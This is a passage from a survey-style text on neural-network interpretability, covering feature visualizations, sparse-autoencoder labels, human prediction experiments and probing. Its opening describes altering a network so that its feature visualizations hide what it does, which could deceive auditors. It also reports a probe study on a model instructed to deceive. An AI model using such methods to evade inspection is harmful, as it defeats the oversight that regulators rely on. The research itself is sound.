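The researchers could shuffle all of the layer's visualizations by copying this circuit across the layer. With a small change, they could make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa. Altering every visualization in the layer reduced the network's accuracy on test photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

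Another of their methods needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers gave a different network, ResNet-50, extra units that stay silent until the activation exceeds the highest level reached on natural images. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

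Both tricks require someone to alter the network, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be a realistic threat. The threat matters most in audits, where a company could give a regulator a network whose pictures hide what it does.

The researchers examined an unaltered InceptionV1 to see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, so they could compare how the earlier layers respond to photographs of a class and to its feature visualization. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, visualizations and photographs of the same class scored roughly 0, which means a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with the "cat" visualization as with a photograph of an aeroplane. The similarity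 rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This is reasonable as a claim about how a network gets from pixels to a class, but it doesn't mean that people will misjudge what a unit responds to. A person could look at the "cat" visualization and correctly guess that the unit responds to cats.

### How little the extremes guarantee

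The same researchers also proved a limit on what a person can learn from a unit's extremes. Suppose someone knows which inputs produce the unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are, and wants to predict the activation for a new input. If they always guess the midpoint, they will never be off by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the worst error is at least half the range. There isn't even a guarantee of telling whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

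Two simple units can have identical visualizations but respond very differently to the same input. Suppose each takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and one computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ while the other computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so perfect visualizations of the two would be identical. For the input (1, 0), however, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Of the kinds of function that Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constants and straight-line functions of a single input allow a viewer to predict the output reliably. If a function is sufficiently smooth, a viewer can still judge whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

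This worst-case result proves that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training tends to produce one. The theorem also doesn't account for people's knowledge of photographs and other networks. Only experiments can show how much feature visualizations help in practice.

### Coffee and coffins

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aim to replace polysemantic neurons with features that each stand for one thing, so a feature's top examples should be a better guide than a neuron's, and sometimes they are. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explored Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using SAEs available through Neuronpedia. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned it up, the model's stated favourite drink changed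 from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 has a very similar label, "references to coffee", but it is active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down it used words such as "casket". The feature's effect on the output matches what activates it, and only the label is wrong. Examples make this mistake easy because ordinary text probably mentions coffee far more often than coffins.

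Other features had similarly misleading labels. One whose label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also active on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Another, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", depended on phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

Ronge and colleagues also tried to tell apart five coffee features in layer 18. For each one, they chose ten terms that fit its label particularly well, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the feature about cafés. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own terms. After adjusting for differences in scale, the researchers found that only two were. Someone who needs a coffee feature for an experiment therefore can't rely on the labels to choose between them.

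The researchers present these selected examples as a caution against generalizing from successes. The examples show that a feature can seem to represent a single concept and still mislead people as neuron 221 did. They don't give a failure rate, so they can't establish how accurate Neuronpedia's labels are overall.

### Do several datasets, wider samples or near misses help?

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a neuron's description on several datasets. Their word counts are good evidence that this filters out false generalizations, since most trends in any one dataset failed to hold in all four. But it doesn't supply the correct description. Their printed examples for neuron 221 suggest three different themes and nothing that unites them. A description that holds on four datasets could also fail on a fifth.

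Another remedy is to show examples from the whole range of activation. This would help with Huszár's unit, because the middle of its range would be full of static. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and two colleagues, recommends this, along with generating a varied set of optimized images. For one unit in InceptionV1, a single optimized image suggested the tops of dogs' heads, but a varied set included images without eyes, which pointed to fur instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. The example is persuasive, but the authors chose it and didn't measure whether varied images improve anyone's predictions. Better evidence comes from the curve detectors, where sorting hundreds of images across the range showed that the description was reliable at high activations and much less so at low ones.

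Even a full range of activating examples doesn't show the texts on which a feature should be active but isn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such failures in an SAE with about a million features. They gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth.

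When a new text failed to activate a feature, the text was not at fault. People who didn't know where the texts came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it. The results are fairly encouraging, because about 94% of these features were active on more than half of their new texts. However, the researchers excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which may have favoured simple features.

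The most direct test is a near-miss input, which contains the surface pattern without the supposed meaning, such as "coffin" when the supposed meaning is coffee, or the meaning without the pattern. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text, and between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These figures include small effects and use the most effective of several ways of inserting the words.

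The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that might leave it inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down", regardless of what came next.

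Near misses are clearly effective at exposing wrong descriptions, but none of the 248 features passed, so it is unclear whether any feature could. Ma and colleagues call their definition of a reasoning feature intentionally strict, and they acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many features. Running the same procedure on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes would help. If Gemini could make that feature fail too, the result would be weaker evidence about reasoning.

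Inventing near misses also takes effort, and the SAEs in the coffee study have more than a million features in total. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that Neuronpedia gives users little guidance on which features to check. Their tool compares several automatically written explanations of each feature and recommends features for a person to inspect. One of its categories for failed explanations, "missed syntax", covers those that overlook a shared piece of a word, as the coffee label did with "coff".

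## Can people predict a unit's response after studying its display?

Neuron 221 and the coffee features show that a display can mislead people, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires an experiment in which people study a unit's display and then predict the unit's response to unseen inputs. Researchers in Tübingen began running such experiments in 2020, and they and others have since repeated them with more people, more networks and stricter controls. All the experiments use image networks and test only activation claims.

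### Photographs against optimized images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much feature visualizations help people understand units in InceptionV1. On one side of a screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side nine that activate it very little. Between them were two photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

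Ten participants predicted a unit's response correctly 82% of the time when they had feature visualizations as reference images and 92% of the time when they had photographs. With no reference images, they were close to chance. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped more. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

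A rough way to read these percentages is to suppose that a person either knows the answer or tosses a coin. Someone who knows the answer on 84% of trials and guesses on the other 16% will be right 92% of the time. By the same reasoning, 82% accuracy means knowing the answer on 64% of trials.

A second experiment with 23 participants produced a wider gap, 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualizations. When the display was reduced to a single strongly activating image, the figures fell to 73% and 64%. People with experience of image networks did no better than people without it, although a modest difference could go undetected in a group this small. It also made little difference whether the units were random or picked by researchers as especially interpretable, so hand-picked examples in publications may be less of a problem than critics feared.

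Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their query images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as references. They reply that natural images are the right test because these displays are meant to explain how a network handles natural images. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish what the participants had understood. Someone who sees nine dogs among the reference images can pick the query image of a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to ears, fur or the lawn behind the dog. The researchers admit that participants' correct answers often surprised them, and that they don't know how people arrived at those answers.

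### Covering part of a photograph

Most of the same group made that shortcut much harder to use in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Both query images were copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering 16% of it. One copy had the square where it reduced the unit's activation the most, and the other had it where the reduction was smallest. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Recognizing a dog doesn't help when both copies show the same dog, so participants need to know which part of the picture activates the unit.

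The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and tested five conditions, each with 50 workers who passed the attention checks. One group saw feature visualizations, one saw photographs and one saw a mixture of both. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and a fifth saw no reference images.

Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 67% with feature visualizations (the paper's abstract gives 68%), and 66% to 67% with the other three displays. So there was no evidence that feature visualizations give people a better grasp of what makes a unit respond than ordinary photographs do. A mixture of the two, which researchers often look at together, was no better either.

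*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

By this definition, the feature visualizations had a utility of 7 percentage points. The coin-tossing model can also include this baseline. If the display reveals the answer on a share k of trials, and people are otherwise right 60% of the time, their accuracy is k + (1 − k) × 0.6. An accuracy of 67% then gives k = (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.175, or about one trial in six.

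People can reach 60% accuracy without a display because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. The researchers tried several simple rules that use no information about the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was correct 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky.

Carelessness among the crowd workers doesn't explain the low scores. The two lead authors answered all the trials themselves and did only 1% to 6% better than the workers, even though they had designed the task and saw the same photographs several times.

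The task may still understate how well people understood the units. A square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part that matters, and in some pairs the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People tended to be more accurate when the difference in activation was larger. Accuracy also varied widely among the 18 units, from below chance for one to high for a few, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black. With so few units from one network, a different selection could noticeably change the average.

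### More networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the original task to test whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. The study tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed its quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images, and others on 400 million.

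Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, whichever network the units came from. No newer network had units that were easier to understand than GoogLeNet's, and photographs helped more than feature visualizations for every network where the researchers compared the two.

For anyone who browses units, the more important result is that accuracy fell when the query images were less extreme. The standard task takes these images from the very ends of a unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers instead used images starting at the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very high, since only 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 would activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and dropped to near chance with feature visualizations. It fell further at the 95th percentile. The units people understood well in the standard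 task weren't reliably the ones they understood in the harder version.

This could be unfair to the participants if a unit responds to one thing at the top of its range and to something else slightly lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the distributions of activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. That shape doesn't rule it out, because responses to several unrelated things can add up to a smooth curve. But if a unit does respond this way, a display that shows only the top of its range is still a poor guide to the rest.

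Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore wrote a program that does the task by measuring how similar each query image looks to the reference images. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. In a new test, 236 people did worse on the units the program had rated hardest than on those it had rated easiest. Because the program uses only visual similarity, much of what the human task measures may be how well people match similar pictures, though a correlation can't establish that people use the same method as the program.

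### Right answers by elimination

The original task allows another shortcut because it also shows participants images that hardly activate the unit. If those images show corn and so does one of the two query images, a participant can infer that the other query image is correct without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, noticed this problem while comparing single neurons with directions that combine many neurons. They ran three experiments with 481 participants. To keep participants from answering by elimination, two experiments matched the two sets of reference images by category, so that a unit with strongly activating pictures of fish would also have weakly activating pictures of fish. In the matched experiment with a network called ResNet50, participants were right 85.1% of the time for directions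 and 76.2% for neurons. For another network, VGG16, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* likewise found that single neurons in AlexNet, an older network, were less interpretable than the directions along which its activations vary most.

Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and acknowledge that the matching was only partly successful. They also didn't measure how often people could find the answer without the informative images. Elimination may therefore have helped more with directions than with neurons, though nothing in the results suggests that it accounts for the whole difference.

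*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing measurement. It repeated the standard task for two networks from the 2023 study, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the unit. These images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should have been right about 50% of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, which has a different design (46 participants, 51.3% to 55.9%).

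Part of the accuracy in the standard task therefore comes from something other than understanding the unit. The size of that part varies between networks, which matters when researchers compare them. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score and conclude that the ranking reverses. The last column here instead uses the coin-tossing model, which divides that improvement by the largest improvement possible.

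| Network | Standard display | Uninformative display | Improvement in percentage points | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

Subtraction puts ViT-B/32 ahead by 3.4 points, but the two networks are practically equal under the other method. Each baseline is also uncertain by about 2 points either way. The experiment is good evidence that the original ranking was unreliable, but only weak evidence for the opposite ranking.

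Borowski and colleagues' control could not have revealed this problem, because participants who saw no reference images had nothing to use for elimination. Photographs probably do help more than feature visualizations, because they also did so when the display contained only strongly activating images. The size of the advantage is less certain. It was 9 points with a single strongly activating image and 19 points with the full display, and some of that difference may arise because photographs are presumably easier to use for elimination than optimized images.

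### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In the first, a participant clicks on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. In the second, a participant describes in a few words what the feature represents and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call these abilities localizability and semanticity.

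One experiment tested SAE features instead of single units. To find features that influence the network's decisions, the researchers took the three that contributed most to the classification of each of 559 photographs from different categories. The display for each feature consisted of a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active.

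A heatmap also serves as the answer key for the clicks. The method behind it, RISE, hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the activation changes. Each pixel then gets a value for how much it seems to contribute. Let p be the share of pixels in the photograph whose value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let p_μ be the share whose value is no higher than the map's average. The score is

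s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is less than p_μ,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise.

Suppose a feature responds to wheels, and a new photograph contains one small bicycle. The heatmap is high around the wheels and low almost everywhere else, so 80% of its pixels may be at or below the average value, which makes p_μ 0.8. A click on a wheel pixel whose value is at least as high as 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click on a road pixel whose value is at least as high as only 60% of the others scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. A click on a pixel with exactly the average value scores 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or over half the picture.

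The researchers call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicking would score 0.5 on average only if exactly half the pixels were below the average. In the bicycle photograph, 80% of random clicks would land below the average and score a mean of 0.25, and the other 20% would land above it and score a mean of 0.75, giving an overall mean of 0.35. The scale is therefore somewhat stricter for features that are active in a small area.

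The researchers score descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measure plausibility with a separate network that relates images to text, which scores how well a description fits small crops from the feature's nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19 on this measure. They measure agreement with another network, which scores how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature are.

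The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants and compared six networks. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from images with category labels. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The first three score columns show medians, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the last shows average confidence.

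| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People could point to features fairly well in all six networks, and they did best with ViT-B. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size. All three measures support this for the networks in the study, but ViT-B is the only supervised network of that size, so the general conclusion depends heavily on it. ViT-S barely beat CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability.

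The networks' accuracy at classifying images didn't predict how well people understood their features. Localizability, a measure of how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image, was a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. That makes sense, because a feature that is active on one small part of a picture gives people something more definite to look for than one that is active across a whole scene. But six networks are too few to separate localizability from other differences among them.

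The heatmaps used for scoring only estimate where a feature is active, and they were made with RISE, the same method used in the display. Participants could therefore have learned the quirks of RISE along with the feature. To check, the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, HSIC. All six scores fell, by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. The poor results for DINOv2 and SigLIP therefore seem reliable, while the difference between ViT-B and the better foundation models may depend on which method produces the heatmaps used for scoring.

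Colin and colleagues report no condition in which people clicked without first seeing the feature's display, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 86 is due to the display. The occlusion experiment showed how far people can get by assuming that the main object matters. The features in the pointing task had contributed strongly to a classification, so many of them were probably active on the main object. Someone who ignored the display and clicked on the animal in every photograph might have scored well above 0.5.

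The plausibility score is limited in a different way, because it measures whether a description fits the photographs in the display but doesn't test it on new ones. If all nine photographs show dogs on grass and the feature responds only to the grass, "dogs" could still score well. The label "references to coffee" had the same kind of fault. The rankings don't depend much on which network is used for scoring. With each of six alternative scoring networks, ViT-B ranked above the four foundation models, and SigLIP ranked last.

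### Confidence and accuracy

A researcher who browses features alone has no correct answers to check against and may rely on how clear a feature seems. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues found that this kind of confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30).

DINOv2 is the clearest example. Participants were more confident about its features than about any other network's, averaging 3.68 out of 5, yet it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Different people tended to describe the same DINOv2 feature differently, though each felt fairly sure of their own description. Some researchers have held up DINOv2's features as highly interpretable, and the study suggests that this reputation may come partly from how clear the features look.

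Average confidence varied little, from 3.38 for SigLIP to 3.68 for DINOv2, so the example suggests only that people feel moderately sure of their descriptions whichever network the features come from, even when their accuracy differs. Noise in the scoring may also explain part of the weak correlation with confidence, because a correct description in unusual words may get a low plausibility score, and two correct descriptions can have little wording in common.

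Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with feature visualizations. But the study compared two kinds of display, whereas a researcher using a feature browser has to decide which of many features, all shown in the same kind of display, they have understood.

People can also underrate how much a display helps them. In the same experiments, participants rated how intuitive feature visualizations seemed as explanations of strongly activating photographs. Their ratings varied greatly and were neutral on average, even though feature visualizations had helped them reach 82% accuracy. Four participants said after the experiment that their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. The experiment didn't measure this, but it fits a task where quick visual matching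 helps.

### From a few minutes' study to real exploration

These experiments measure what people learn from a fixed display in a short time. Crowd workers in the occlusion experiment averaged less than seven minutes, including instructions and practice. Participants in Colin and colleagues' studies took 10 to 13 minutes. By comparison, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors spent months on ten curve detectors.

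More time would probably help people predict a unit's response, particularly if they could use it to run tests. Participants in these studies could not choose a new photograph and see how the unit responded, as the test box on a feature page allows. Someone who suspected that a unit responds to grass and not dogs could not test it with a photograph of an empty lawn. The experiments may therefore underestimate what a careful researcher can learn.

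Fixed displays also protect participants from some mistakes. The experimenters chose the unit, the question and the test images, and participants answered every question. A researcher who browses freely can skip confusing units, settle on the first striking pattern and never test it. We can't tell from the experiments whether the benefits of free exploration outweigh these risks.

Most participants had no training in machine learning. The available comparisons suggest this made little difference, but experts have few opportunities to use their knowledge when they must choose between two photographs. Expertise may matter more for thinking of a near miss such as "coffin", or for recognizing when a pattern could come from the dataset instead of the network.

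The percentages don't transfer directly to browsers for language models either. Reading nine passages takes longer than looking at nine photographs, and the relevant pattern may be part of a word or something several sentences earlier. None of the tasks tested whether people could tell how a unit or feature affects the network's output.

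## Do probing dashboards and circuit graphs show what a model uses?

Displays of single units reveal little about how a network reaches its output. Probing dashboards and attribution graphs seem to reveal more, but they don't reliably show what the network uses. A probe picks up any information that helps it predict its labels, whether or not the network relies on that information. So even if a dashboard shows that a chatbot represents its user as a teenager, that estimate may not shape the chatbot's answers. The arrows in an attribution graph lead to the answer, but they are estimates that can be far off.

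### How a probe produces a reading

To train a probe, a researcher runs texts that people have labelled, for example as being about dogs or not, through the network and saves the activations h at one layer. A program then adjusts the probe's weights W and constant b until Wh + b is high for texts about dogs and low for the others, while the network stays unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new texts.

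In the earlier toy layer, the activations are (3, 3) for dogs, (3, −3) for bread and (−3, 3) for contracts. A probe with W = (1, 1) and b = −3 outputs 3 for dogs and −3 for the other two subjects. The usual formula for converting an output z to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), gives 95% for dogs and 5% for the others. Dashboards with live readings show percentages like these.

Other dashboards plot accuracy by layer, which requires a separate probe for each layer. The curve shows only where a probe can recover the subject, but a user who sees it climb from 60% near the input to 95% in the middle may conclude that the network works out the subject there and then uses it. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a different kind of probe may recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences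 more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that researchers still use. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be 3 and "run" always 17. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The check compares the two accuracies:

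selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe can memorize almost any labelling, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo.

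Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than those on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which alone often indicates its part of speech. Probes reached 96.3% accuracy even on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations, compared with 96.6% on the trained second layer, so a plot of accuracy by layer would hardly distinguish the two.

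*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best probe for that task just memorizes each word's tag. This is a good reason not to use selectivity to measure how much grammatical information a network encodes, though low selectivity is still a sign that a probe has room to memorize.

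Current studies choose controls to test for likely shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), which probes models for geometric properties of technical drawings, also compares its probes with probes on a randomly initialized network and on the raw input.

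These controls help establish that a reading comes from something the network has learned. They can't establish that the network does anything with it.

### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data designed to make a particular property useless for the task. One version of the data contained only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help the networks decide.

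The researchers then probed the networks with sentences in both tenses. The probes identified the tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, accuracy was 80% to 83%. Probes for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information was in the networks before they learned the task, because they started from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers another program had learned for each word. When Ravichander and colleagues used random lists instead, probing accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%.

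Their networks were small and predate today's language models. A modern model learns to predict the next word in text where tense often helps, so it would be hard to find a common grammatical property that never helps it do this. But on an individual prompt, a model may still encode a property without using it. For example, it may encode the tense of a question about Dallas without using it to name the capital of Texas.

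### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see what gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the last layer of BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, then removed the direction or directions it used from the activations. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). They repeated this with new classifiers trained on what was left, until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the resulting activations.

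Removing many directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that this control accounts for how much of the activation is removed, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tasks account for what a probe can memorize.

The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

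| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

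Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. The start of a phrase is also easy to read from the activations, with accuracy well above the 59% that comes from always guessing the more common label, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations destroys most of the model's ability even when the dimensions are chosen at random.

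Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated, but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The result for phrase starts is more convincing than the correlation.

Calling phrase boundaries "unused" needs qualifying, because in these tests BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Earlier layers may also have used phrase boundaries before the last layer received them.

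### Accurate probes with no effect

Work from 2026 explains one way in which an accurate probe can miss what a model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. If the activations vary independently along a set of directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the number, σ² is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, has λ = 0.

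Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the year, after rescaling. Its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. Another direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, about what chance would produce with 100 examples. Its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, which is 40 times as large. A penalty of λ = 10 reduces the weights to about 0.244 and 0.01. Without the penalty, the probe points almost entirely along a direction that the network may never use.

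Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts that name a person and continue "was born in 19". They paired people and copied the activation along the probe's direction from the first person's run into the second's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the decade of the first person's birth.

With the unpenalized probe, the mean squared error between the predictions and that decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalized probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4. Yet the unpenalized probe fitted the years much better, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.25 for the penalized probe, so someone choosing a probe by its fit would have picked the one with no effect.

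Testing on new people would have revealed this probe's flaw, because its error rose to 0.38. But the same check failed in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. There, the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalized one on unseen sequences and still had almost no effect. The penalized probes worked because the researchers chose λ by running interventions, so an arbitrary penalty may not be enough. They tested only one large model, and their theory doesn't cover probes for categories, which are more common.

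A probe's direction can also affect the output while giving a poor idea of which features are responsible. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B as the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. The researchers ranked the model's SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by their effect on the answer, estimated from derivatives. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

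Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison favored the shared features, because the researchers had selected them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap narrowed when they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

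In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed. Of these, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True", whether or not the statement is true.

### Can an intervention mislead as well?

The direction that worked best for birth years came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trying interventions and keeping what changes the output as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a search can find a direction the network doesn't normally use.

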